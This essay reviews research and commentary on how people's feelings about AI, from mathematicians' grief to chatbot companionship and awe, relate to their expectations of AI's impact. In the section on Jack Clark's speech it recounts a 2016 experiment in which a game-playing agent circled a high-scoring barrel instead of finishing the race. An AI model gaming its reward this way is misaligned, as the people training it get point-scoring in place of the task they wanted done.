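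This is slightly puzzling, since digesting a proof is a way of understanding it. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and you can walk across, but you won't know why the bridge had to be there if you have never touched the rock in the valley. For this person, understanding seems to come from searching for the proof, so reading someone else's finished proof can't provide it.

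Some of the distress was about how other people used AI. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had been working on for months, and they agreed to tackle it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents complained that supervisors answered their questions with "just ask AI" or sent them AI proofs to check. A student can feel betrayed or neglected in these situations without feeling anything towards the program.

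The percentages probably overstate how upset young mathematicians are in general. The survey began as a small questionnaire in one department, meant to help students write to their faculty about the trouble AI was causing. It then spread to nearly 60 institutions, and people who were worried had more reason to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues say their volunteers aren't a representative sample. Many respondents may also stay in mathematics. Although 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, fewer than one in ten had decided to do so.

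Even so, the survey is good evidence that many people who use AI for routine tasks are deeply troubled by it. In Manoli and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT users felt at least as threatened by AI as Replika users did.

### Loss and pleasure in the same job

Established mathematicians have also been grieving, including some whose jobs are safe. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels as if Archimedes were writing to people like him. Thompson concludes that AI has interrupted a centuries-old conversation between human beings. But Strogatz also said he was exhilarated some days.

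According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He can still prove theorems for pleasure. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes the general mood among researchers as a mix of fascination and unease.

Others are mostly pleased. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career, and he has used it to prove theorems and proofread exams. Charles Fefferman, who is 77, thinks it could make senior researchers bolder, because they could quickly try ideas that once seemed too unlikely to be worth the effort. Yang-Hui He, whom Bischoff interviewed for *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, also thinks the transformation of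 mathematical work is good.

Programmers expressed a similar range of feelings in 2023, when AI could do far less of their work. In *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*, James Somers said he wanted to write a eulogy for coding and kept thinking of Lee Sedol. Simon Willison was delighted that he could now take on small projects he would previously have thought not worth the time, as he explained in *AI-enhanced development makes me more ambitious with my projects*. Kent Beck, a veteran programmer, wrote on Twitter that 90 per cent of his skills had become worthless, while the remaining 10 per cent had become a thousand times more powerful.

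Somers valued the craft, while Willison was excited about what he could finish. A program can take over work that is one person's favourite part of the job and another's biggest obstacle. This reading is plausible, but it is based only on what a few people chose to publish.

Teachers disagree too. Daily Nous' *Grieving What AI Has Taken from Learning* describes how Jane Sloan Peters, a professor of religious studies, choked up while telling her class that she grieved because people no longer struggled towards ideas of their own. An anonymous adjunct lecturer replied in the comments that learning with AI was exhilarating. The adjunct had been using LLMs to study classical music, the *Aeneid* and formal methods in philosophy, and thought the grievers were being too dramatic because "it's just ChatGPT".

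That reply misses that Peters was mourning a kind of learning, and the joy of watching students do it, rather than anything about ChatGPT. The adjunct was also talking about learning by choice, whereas many of Peters's students presumably want a grade. Both could be right about what they had seen. Another commenter, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, said that LLMs let non-specialists learn things they couldn't before, and that he also grieved for what education was losing.

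### Why many tool users feel nothing of the kind

Most people who ask a chatbot to shorten a letter don't go through anything like this. Even in the mathematicians' survey, about 13 per cent reported no change in their motivation. Whether tool users are moved may depend on the tasks they give AI, what they have at stake and how quickly they get used to it, but the evidence for these explanations is uneven.

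People may be unmoved because they use AI for tasks they don't care about. A man who has never taken pride in his cover letters doesn't lose a source of pride when a chatbot writes one. He is also unlikely to see AI do something he thought only a gifted person could do. The mathematicians' answers give this idea some support. Most of those who described their use let AI search the literature, but many would be very unhappy if it solved their own problem. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly. Researchers could ask people which parts of their work they are proud of, randomly assign AI to take over either one of those parts or a chore, and compare how the two groups feel a month later.

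Other evidence, mostly indirect, also suggests that people's feelings about AI depend on what they have at stake. The commentary by 严肃的人口学八卦 argues that senior mathematicians can use AI to extend judgement they already have, while young ones may lose the easier problems that would have helped them develop it. It also cites two international surveys by the Pew Research Center. In 2025, older people were more anxious about AI in general, but in 2026 people aged 18 to 34 were by far the most worried about its effect on work. This fits the idea that people worry more when their careers are still ahead of them. However, the surveys covered different countries, and general concern about AI is not the same as worry about jobs, so the change over time is less certain than the age gap in 2026.

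Money and job security can't be the whole explanation, because Duminil-Copin and Strogatz were already at the top of their profession. People's sense of who they are can also be at stake. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni separated economic concerns from threats to self-worth in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019). Participants generally preferred that other workers lose their jobs to humans rather than robots, but preferred robots when they imagined losing their own. Being replaced by a robot seemed less threatening to their self-worth than being replaced by a person, but more threatening to their economic future.

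One likely reason is that people don't usually compare themselves with machines; few accountants, for example, feel inferior to a spreadsheet. This could help explain why so many people who see AI as a tool are unmoved by it, and why the exceptions include people like Lee, who had built much of his life around being the best at something. But the participants were imagining a replacement, and they might feel differently if it happened.

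Hagen's *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026) asks mathematicians about their feelings and their position in the profession and the economy, to see how far one depends on the other. He says it isn't meant to be rigorous, so its explanations may be better than its statistics.

People's social responses to machines may fade once the novelty wears off, as Heyselaar argues, but that doesn't mean dread will too. Someone can stop saying "please" to a chatbot within weeks and still worry about her career for years. Lee was still talking about his defeat eight years later.

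The same Chinese commentary reports that, in its own survey, university students who used AI more and knew more about it were more anxious about being replaced, not less. Frequent users may have a better idea of what AI can do, or they may be studying subjects, such as programming, in which AI is a stronger competitor.

A technology that keeps changing is also hard to get used to. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) describes how AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding idea, days before the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" at the field's largest congress in July 2026. By September, AI had also solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Lee had to adjust to one defeat, whereas these mathematicians had a new shock every few weeks. Asking the same 268 people again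 after a year without such shocks could show whether the distress lasts.

Some people may also react less emotionally to things they consider terrible. In the comments on Peters's essay, the philosopher Daniel Weltman wrote that he was good at not letting awful things get to him and hadn't done much grieving. But he was also astonished at how much damage LLMs had done to people's intellects, and sometimes thought it would be a miracle if civilisations didn't collapse within a generation or two.

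## Why might feeling make AI seem transformative, and why might it not?

Hugo Duminil-Copin wept over what AI had already done to mathematics. Other people may first feel that a chatbot understands them, and then come to expect that AI will change the world. Writers on AI disagree about how far feelings distort people's judgement of the technology. Some think this matters less than it seems, either because bonds with chatbots are themselves a large change, or because institutions will determine how fast AI changes anything.

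### From feeling understood to expecting a revolution

People normally make sense of what someone says by assuming that the speaker has beliefs and intentions. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, argues that readers do the same with text from a language model, and so supply much of the coherence they find in it. Weizenbaum had said something similar about ELIZA.

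Personal conversation makes this easier. Noema's *The Model Is The Message* describes the transcripts of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient. He asked LaMDA about its hopes and fears, and whether it approved of its situation at Google. Its replies depended on the conversation so far, so a question about fear was likely to produce an answer about fear. The article finds "wishful projection" in the transcripts, but also suggests that the exchange may involve some real intelligence.

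*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) accuses the media and some researchers of ascribing understanding, general reasoning and even sentience to AI without good grounds, and of claiming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI usually means a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The full argument that feeling inflates people's estimates goes roughly like this:

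1. People who talk to a chatbot about personal matters get fluent, sympathetic replies.
2. These replies make some of them feel that the chatbot understands them.
3. People who feel understood conclude that the chatbot is intelligent in general, because a person who understood them so well could do many other things too.
4. A program can produce fluent, sympathetic replies without being intelligent in general.
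5. These people therefore expect more of AI than the evidence supports.

The weakest premise is the third, that people who feel understood go on to infer general intelligence. People can love a dog without believing it has general intelligence, and they seem to make a similar distinction with chatbots. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz, participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to follow its advice. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, a warmer manner did raise ratings of usefulness a little, which gives the premise some support. But finding a chatbot slightly more useful is very different from expecting it to transform the economy.

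The argument also applies only to people who judge AI by their conversations with it. It can't explain why a mathematician who has never confided in a chatbot expects AI to take over her field.

### Enchanted determinism

Awe, like affection, could lead people to overestimate AI. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) criticise how some people describe deep learning, the technique of training many-layered networks on large amounts of data. These people present it as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, but also as accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and character.

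The word "enchanted" alludes to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces because they believed they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning is a form of calculation, yet its developers often can't explain why it works so well. Campolo and Crawford quote several AI researchers who compare their field to magic or alchemy.

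One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. A Wired reporter called one of the program's moves beautiful and wrote that machines were now capable of "moments of genius", and Lee said he was speechless. Campolo and Crawford object that the program was only doing mathematical optimisation on a scale beyond any human player. That may make AlphaGo less mysterious, but it still won, and learning exactly how a program works doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to think it can do less.

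Campolo and Crawford distinguish enchanted determinism, which operates when systems succeed, from ordinary hype, which covers up a technology's failures. They worry mainly about responsibility. In 2018, two Stanford researchers reported that a deep-learning system could identify men's sexual orientation from photographs 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for human judges. Campolo and Crawford think these impressive figures drew attention away from what the system had detected and from whether anyone should make such predictions. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, likewise describe how talk of magic helps developers avoid legal and moral responsibility.

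Enchanted determinism therefore supports the inflation argument less than it appears to. Awe may stop people from asking who is responsible for a system, or what it has really learned, even when they judge its performance correctly.

### Clark's creature

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is openly afraid of AI and thinks its abilities justify his fear. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls seeing frightening shapes in his bedroom at night as a child. When he turned on the light, they were a pile of clothes or a lampshade. But with AI, he says, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

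In answer to an audience question, Clark said his argument did not depend at all on AI being sentient. He is frightened because something very complex is happening inside these systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. He would feel the same even if their apparent self-awareness were only an imitation of a person.

His reasons are mostly about what AI does. For a decade he had watched new abilities appear as developers used more computing power. In Anthropic's tests, its latest model showed more signs of being aware of its own situation than earlier ones. AI tools were already writing some of the code used to build later systems.

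Clark also describes an experiment from 2016, when he worked at OpenAI. Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for a high score. Instead of finishing the race, the boat kept going in circles, hitting the same high-scoring barrel and catching fire. The program racked up points when its makers wanted it to win the race, and people can understand that problem without seeing a mind in the boat.

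Clark's argument therefore does not need the word "creature". The word may even weaken it, because he writes as if AI must be either a creature or a predictable machine. A chemical plant can be dangerous and hard to predict without being a creature, so people can call AI a tool and fear it without contradicting themselves.

Clark says he was already "a little frightened" in the days of GPT-1 and GPT-2, language models that could do very little by today's standards, so his feelings did not entirely follow AI's abilities. He was afraid of what he expected AI to become. That forecast has held up well, but feelings can affect which forecasts people find convincing. Clark says he is sceptical by temperament and came to his view reluctantly, which is some evidence that his feelings did not sway him, though he also works for a company that benefits if people think AI is powerful.

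Campolo and Crawford would probably see enchanted determinism in Clark's speech, which describes AI as a mysterious and immensely powerful creature. But Clark doesn't use this mystery to excuse the people who build AI. He urges the public to force AI companies, including his own, to publish data about jobs, mental health and systems that pursue the wrong goals.

### Explaining a belief without refuting it

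Clark also explains his opponents' views psychologically. He says many people "desperately want to believe" that AI is only a pile of clothes on a chair, and that others are spending a lot of money to persuade them. Critics of AI companies explain their own opponents' views in a similar way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace current debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that its dream still shapes them.

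Both explanations could be correct without showing that the beliefs they explain are false. If a father is certain that his daughter will win a place at a conservatoire, and would be certain however badly she played, his confidence tells you nothing about her chances. You would have to hear her play to judge them, and it would be a mistake to raise your estimate because he is sure or lower it because he is biased.

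The same point can be put as a rule of probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

If 90 per cent of people attached to a chatbot would call AI transformative whether or not it was, their opinion would not change the odds that it is, because the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1. If they would be somewhat less likely to call AI transformative when it was not, their opinion would be weak evidence that it is.

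Showing that a belief comes from feeling matters most when the believer has no other support for it. Someone who expects an AI revolution only because a chatbot comforted her after a funeral has little reason to expect one. But when people cite proofs, working software or changes in hiring, others can check that evidence without knowing how anyone feels about it.

### More apparent mind from the same model

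Cochinescu (2026) argues in *Perceived AGI* that people's feelings about chatbots need not closely follow the chatbots' abilities, so one can seem to have more of a mind than another that is equally able. He starts from the observation that LLMs are very capable but often seem flat in long conversations. A system can do well on every test, he writes, and "still feel like a vending machine".

Cochinescu proposes four kinds of behaviour that lead people to attribute an inner life to a chatbot:

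- **Time:** it seems to have its own daily rhythm and to go on existing between conversations.
- **Truth:** it admits doubts and mistakes, and changes its mind.
- **Entropy:** it avoids repeating itself but keeps a recognisable character.
- **Love:** it is partial to one particular user and remembers their relationship.

A behaviour counts only if developers could increase or reduce it without changing the underlying model. For example, they could have a chatbot send a student an unprompted message on the morning of her driving test. The model would reason no better than before, but she might feel that somebody had been thinking about her.

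The paper contains six predictions and no data from human participants. Cochinescu considers two of them ready to test. They are that a chatbot will seem to have more of a mind if it sometimes starts the conversation, and if it varies the timing of its messages. He acknowledges an earlier study in which virtual characters were no more believable when they acted on their own initiative. He also runs a companion app that sends unprompted messages and double replies, so he has a stake in the results.

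But his general claim already has some support, because Kadambi and colleagues made the same Gemini model seem more human just by changing its instructions. The impression of a mind is therefore a poor measure of ability. This supports the premise that a program can seem to understand people without being generally intelligent, but not the weaker premise that people infer general intelligence from that impression. Researchers could test both at once by asking Cochinescu's future participants how much of their own work they think the chatbot could do.

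People may also underrate a very capable program if its flat manner makes it seem mindless.

### The AI effect

The historian Pamela McCorduck described a recurring pattern in AI research, now called the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, critics said it had won by brute force rather than by understanding chess.

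For decades, researchers treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, as a landmark. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025) that AI passed it "with little fanfare, or even recognition".

Redefining intelligence in this way can be fair. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess at the highest level, and people learned from Deep Blue that it didn't. The change becomes suspicious when someone moves the standard after every success, regardless of what the machine did or how. One way to detect this would be to have people write down what AI would have to do to impress them, then show them their answers when it does.

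The AI effect may lead people who use chatbots as tools to underestimate the technology. A man who sees a chatbot as clever autocomplete may give it no credit for finding a flaw in his contract, because that now seems like something autocomplete can do. Campolo and Crawford's description of AlphaGo as mere optimisation could be another example. But nobody seems to have tested whether tool users are more prone to this tendency than people who are fond of a chatbot.

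Whether a machine counts as intelligent also doesn't settle whether it is transformative. Machines that read the addresses on envelopes changed how post offices work, though few people think they are intelligent. Someone who uses a chatbot as a plain tool could be right that it doesn't understand anything and still be badly wrong about what it will do to her profession.

### Different tasks, different evidence

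People may also disagree about AI because they have seen it do different things. A retired teacher might ask a chatbot only for synonyms and museum opening times, while her son, a programmer, gives an AI agent a day's work each morning and finds most of it done by lunchtime. He expects AI to change the world and she doesn't, but their feelings need not explain the difference, since she has only seen AI answer simple questions.

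Even among people who use AI equally often, how capable it seems may depend on their work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where they say it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. But when they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Programmers can run a program and mathematicians can check a proof, so both may see AI at its best. A historian who asks for an original interpretation of the French Revolution may be less impressed, and her judgment may be right for her own field.

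This supports the exposure explanation only indirectly, since Kapoor and colleagues studied what AI can do rather than what users believe. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already think AI is powerful are more willing to trust it with a day's work. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by teaching a random half of a group to delegate long tasks and asking everyone a few months later how transformative they expect AI to be.

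Some people may have high estimates of AI because they have had more exposure to it, rather than because feeling inflates their estimates. This explanation fits well with Clark's view. He works at a company where engineers use AI to build AI, and he may be more frightened than most people because he has seen more of what it can do. The explanation also suggests that people who mainly confide in a chatbot could underestimate AI. A woman who talks to her Replika for three hours every evening may know it well as a companion but never learn what other systems can do with a large codebase.

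### When the bond is the transformation

Sherry Turkle thinks people's attachment to chatbots is itself changing society, regardless of what the programs are. According to MIT's summary of her *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), AI now threatens our capacity for attachment as social media threatened our attention. She is certain that chatbots feel nothing in return. She told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, that after the best conversation of your life, ChatGPT "doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself".

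In Turkle's account, the change happens gradually. A chatbot is always available, always supportive and requires nothing in return. In Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, she says that people who get used to this begin to judge other people by what a chatbot can deliver. A friend who is tired or thinks you were in the wrong starts to seem like a bad friend. People also lose practice at getting along with each other. Meanwhile, governments cut funding for therapy and social work, and technology companies offer chatbots to fill the gap.

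People have long felt affection for objects, and many name their cars. Car owners do all the pretending themselves, but a chatbot adds to the pretence by calling itself "I". *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes Turkle, who calls this a deception and "the original sin of artificial intimacy".

Turkle's position has the great strength of not depending on AI getting any better, since people could go on replacing friends with chatbots even if progress stopped tomorrow. It is less clear how many are doing so. The summary of her book says that over 70 per cent of teenagers "rely on AI for companionship and emotional support". About the same share of American teenagers told Common Sense Media that they had *tried* an AI companion, but far fewer told Pew that they had used chatbots for emotional support. The experiments lasting a few weeks also found little effect on loneliness, although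 a slow change in what people expect of their friends might take years to appear.

Suleyman expects the transformation to be political. He argues that developers could soon build "seemingly conscious AI", which has no inner experience but shows all the outward signs of it. Such an AI would combine fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims about its own experiences, a sense of self and the ability to set and pursue goals. Writing in August 2025, he thought this would take two or three years and require no scientific breakthrough. Many of these features are useful on their own, which makes them hard for developers to leave out. A chatbot that remembers your allergies is a better assistant, but the same memory lets it talk about your past conversations as shared experiences.

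He expects some users to see such an AI as a tool, some as something like a pet, and some, though only a few at first, as a conscious being. He thinks the last group will campaign for the AI's rights. Their opponents will be unable to prove them wrong, because nobody can observe another's consciousness directly, and societies will face a bitter new dispute. He calls the question of whether the AI really is conscious "a distraction" for now, because the social effects will be real either way.

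His more recent writing relies less on this neutral position. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) states that AIs are not conscious and argues that consciousness probably requires a living body. He warns that if the opposite view takes hold, it will "shake the foundations of our society". He also criticises Anthropic for training Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, since Claude's uncertainty about itself is then a product of its training. Anthropic's document says the question is open enough to justify caution. Suleyman is right that a model's statements about itself are poor evidence if its developers trained it to make them, but this applies equally to a model trained to deny being conscious. In November 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Suleyman would consider rights for AI if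 he saw evidence of consciousness.

The share of Americans who think some AI is sentient has barely changed since 2021, which is evidence against a sudden rise in belief. But a small group can still have a large effect if it cares enough, as the #keep4o campaigners did when they initially got GPT-4o brought back.

### When institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues think AI is transformative, but that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. This is compatible with calling AI a normal technology, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already called electricity and the internet "normal" too in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). None of them says much about users' feelings, but their argument implies that neither affection for a chatbot nor awe at its abilities is a good guide to how fast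 the world will change.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. Many people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, but new drugs have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Suppose it takes ten years to develop a drug: three to find a promising compound and seven to test it and get it approved. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the process still takes 7.3 years. Even if AI could find the compound instantly, it would take seven. Shortening it further would require changing how trials work, the kind of reform they want to study.

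They mainly disagree with people who expect superintelligent AI to easily overcome such obstacles, a view they attribute to many chief executives of AI companies. The two sides differ over how much a very intelligent system could do without the cooperation of regulators, hospitals and patients, and people's fondness for ChatGPT isn't evidence for either side.

People's feelings about AI may be poor evidence of what it can do, but they still affect how soon people and institutions use it. Kapoor and colleagues list professional norms and political pushback among the things that slow AI down. They also say that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Some of that resistance is surely fear. A hospital may delay using a good diagnostic system because its doctors are proud of their judgement, or adopt a bad one because its director is in awe of AI.

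### What each position predicts

The positions differ most clearly in their predictions about what would happen if developers changed a chatbot's manner or its abilities, but not both. The table also includes the explanation from exposure. These predictions are inferences from the arguments, since few of the writers state them in this form.

| Position | Chatbots become warmer but no more able | Chatbots become more able but no warmer |
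|---|---|---|
| Feeling inflates people's estimates | People expect AI to change more | People who judge AI by conversation hardly notice |
| Feeling follows ability | Expectations stay the same | Expectations rise, along with awe and fear |
| The bond is the transformation | Private life and politics change more | Little changes unless people also grow more attached |
| Institutions set the pace | The pace of change stays about the same | Change speeds up only as fast as organisations adapt |
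| People have seen different tasks | Expectations stay the same | Expectations rise among people who give AI difficult work |

A survey showing that emotional users expect more change from AI would not be enough to choose between these positions. If feelings that develop through personal conversation inflate people's estimates, people who feel affection for a chatbot should expect more change than others who give AI the same tasks. If Clark is right, people who feel awe and fear of the technology should expect more change, and affection should make little difference. If exposure explains the disagreement, neither kind of feeling should predict much among people who have seen AI do similar work.

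Turkle and Suleyman's position is the hardest to test by asking people for forecasts. A man who has stopped calling his friends because he prefers his chatbot may still tell a pollster that AI will never have much effect.

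## Do people who feel more about AI expect more change from it?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people's feelings about AI affect how much change they expect from it, which would require measuring both. Most existing studies measure something related, such as how willing people are to use AI or whether they think it will do more harm than good. These studies suggest that people who feel more awe at AI are more enthusiastic about using it, but give little reason to think that awe makes people judge AI more capable. Few of them cover affection for a chatbot.

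How much change people expect from AI is also separate from whether they welcome it. A translator who thinks AI will destroy her profession expects enormous change and hates the prospect, while a man who enjoys his chatbot's recipes may expect AI to change little beyond his cooking. A survey that covers only whether AI's effects will be positive or negative would classify him as the optimist but wouldn't show that she expects far more change.

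### People who know less about AI are keener to use it

The best-known evidence comes from Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. Their seven studies mostly found that people who know less about AI are more open to using it. In most of the studies, they measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test instead of asking people how much they thought they knew. They also asked several groups to guess the result. In each group, at least 63 per cent expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at such people.

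The first study compared 27 countries. It measured literacy with an index of each country's AI talent, based on job titles, programming activity and coursework. It measured receptivity with a poll from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, which asked whether people agreed with four statements. One was that products and services using AI would "profoundly change my daily life" in the next three to five years. The others were that these products make life easier, that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and that companies using AI are as trustworthy as other companies.

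People in countries with less AI talent were more likely to agree with each statement. A country with half the talent score of another had average agreement about 6 percentage points higher, or about 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy.

The statement about daily life is the closest these studies come to measuring how much change people expect. But agreement with the four statements was strongly correlated across countries, so people may have been expressing general enthusiasm for AI rather than predicting change. The talent index also reflects how many specialists a country has, which is a poor guide to what the people polled knew about AI.

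Another study tested individuals. Its 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test, looked at a report written by ChatGPT, and then rated how far they would use such a program for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). On average, each extra correct answer on the test went with a rating 0.05 points lower, or half a point for ten more correct answers. The ratings measure willingness to use AI, and a student could hand in a chatbot's poem without expecting AI to bring about wider change.

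### More awe, but a lower estimate of what AI can do

In the most relevant of the seven studies, 1,000 adults answered questions about awe, fear and AI's abilities. They rated how much they agreed with statements such as that AI seems like wizardry and that thinking about it gives them goosebumps. They also rated whether AI could do seven tasks, such as composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane. All the scales ran from 1 to 7, and the literacy test had 17 questions.

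| Measure | Change for each extra correct answer | Someone with 15 correct answers compared with someone with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Awe | −0.14 | 0.70 lower |
| Seeing AI as magical | −0.13 | 0.65 lower |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.09 | 0.45 lower |
| Receptivity | −0.04 | 0.20 lower |
| Judged capability | +0.07 | 0.35 higher |

The middle column gives Tully and colleagues' regression coefficients (B). A coefficient of −0.14 means that people who got one more answer right rated their awe 0.14 points lower on average. These relationships are weak. The reported statistics imply that test scores account for about 4 per cent of the variation in awe, 2 per cent in judged capability and half a per cent in receptivity.

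People who knew less about AI felt more awe but thought AI could do less. Tully and colleagues explain the awe by comparing AI to a magic trick, which impresses an audience because they can't see how it works. For example, someone who thinks that only a person with a sense of humour could judge a joke will be more amazed when a program does it than someone who knows that a program can find patterns in thousands of rated jokes.

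Judging what AI can do takes a different kind of knowledge. People who follow the field are more likely to have heard that a program can compose a song or fly a plane, and they can learn this without feeling any wonder. Low expectations may even add to awe, because people are more surprised when a program does something they thought was impossible.

However, these results show only that awe and judged capability are each related to test scores, not that people who feel awe think AI is less capable. If knowledge were the only link between awe and judged capability, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with the test score, −0.21 × 0.15, or about −0.03, which is practically zero. Awe could still raise estimates of AI's capability among people who know equally little about it. To test this, researchers would need to compare awe and judged capability among people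 with the same test score.

People who knew less about AI were more afraid that it would turn against humans, make them obsolete or make them lose their humanity, even though they thought AI could do less. They may have been thinking of what AI will become rather than what it can do now. Since all of these would be enormous changes, the result gives some support to the idea that people with stronger feelings about AI expect more change from it. However, the questions began "I fear that", so they measured the feeling and the expectation together.

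*Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary that Tully, Longoni and Appel wrote for marketers, describes people who know more about AI as more critical of it and focused on its technical limitations and ethical concerns. In the researchers' studies, however, these people generally considered AI more capable and more ethical than others did, although they were less enchanted by it.

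### Tasks that seem to need a human

If awe explains why people who know less are keener on AI, the pattern should weaken or disappear for tasks that don't inspire awe. The last study tested this with ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same field. In journalism, for example, one task was writing an opinionated editorial, which people think takes distinctly human qualities such as beliefs, and the other was checking sources. The researchers randomly gave each of 1,006 people one set of tasks or the other and asked whether they would prefer a human or an AI to make the key decisions.

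Each extra correct answer on the literacy test lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale for tasks like the editorial, and raised it by 0.08 points for tasks like checking sources. Tully and colleagues conclude that when a task doesn't seem magical, people who know more about AI prefer it because they think it is more capable.

This reversal is good evidence that people who know less about AI aren't simply more receptive to anything that uses it. It is weaker evidence about awe, since people who know how LLMs work may prefer a human writer for an unrelated reason, such as believing that an editorial should express somebody's real opinion.

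### What mediation analysis cannot prove

The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. They first estimated how much less magical AI seemed to people for each extra correct answer. They then estimated how much more receptive people were for each extra point of magic, comparing people with the same test score. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, the part of the link between test scores and receptiveness that magic would explain if the assumed order of causes is right.

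In a study of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the American population, each correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.10 points, and the indirect effect through the sense of magic was between 0.01 and 0.03. Even on the researchers' assumptions, the sense of magic explains only about 10 to 30 per cent of the link between correct answers and preference. In the study of awe, the indirect effect through magic and then awe was between 0.02 and 0.05, about as large as the whole link, but that link was only 0.04.

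The method can't show that the causes run in the assumed order. People who already like AI may be more willing to call it magical, and the calculation could look just as convincing in that case. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey says. If they also did worse on the test, they would seem to have less knowledge and more awe, fear and receptivity. This tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation, because people with low scores rated AI as less capable, and because the pattern reversed for some tasks.

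Researchers could show that knowledge reduces awe, and that less awe makes people less receptive, only by teaching some people about AI and comparing them with others. Tully and colleagues didn't do this, because it is hard to change how much people know in a short time. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni calls their work "purely descriptive". The closest thing to such an experiment suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues' short video explaining how LLMs generate text made viewers feel more positive about LLMs than people who watched no video did.

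Longoni also suggests that programmers feel a different kind of magic, which comes from excitement about a technology they know well. This is her opinion, but it would fit people like Jack Clark, whose fear of AI grew as he watched it improve. The literacy tests measure what the public knows, and a pattern among people who get 10 to 15 answers right may not hold for people who build the systems.

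### The pattern is weaker for chatbots

The findings may have little bearing on chatbots, according to a reanalysis of one of the seven studies. In that study, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, and the researchers averaged the answers. In the reanalysis, *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps.

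The original result held for the average of all five kinds of tool. It came mostly from the four less familiar kinds, which 65 to 78 per cent of people had never used. For each standard deviation of extra literacy, the odds that someone had tried one of these four fell by about a third. The odds for writing assistants fell by only 6 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

The question remains open for chatbots because the result depends on which other differences between people the analysis adjusts for. When Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same factors as the original study, including people's general readiness to adopt technology, those who knew less about AI did use writing assistants significantly more often. The safest conclusion is that people who know less about AI are more likely to have tried a variety of AI products, but it is uncertain whether they use ChatGPT more.

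### Feeling positive about AI and fearing it less

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a mid-2023 Sentience Institute survey of 1,099 American adults, which covered their feelings about AI, the minds they saw in LLMs and the dangers they expected. People who saw more of a mind in LLMs also felt more positive towards AI, on a measure that combined awe, respect, admiration, compassion, pride and excitement. They also tended to see AI as less of a threat.

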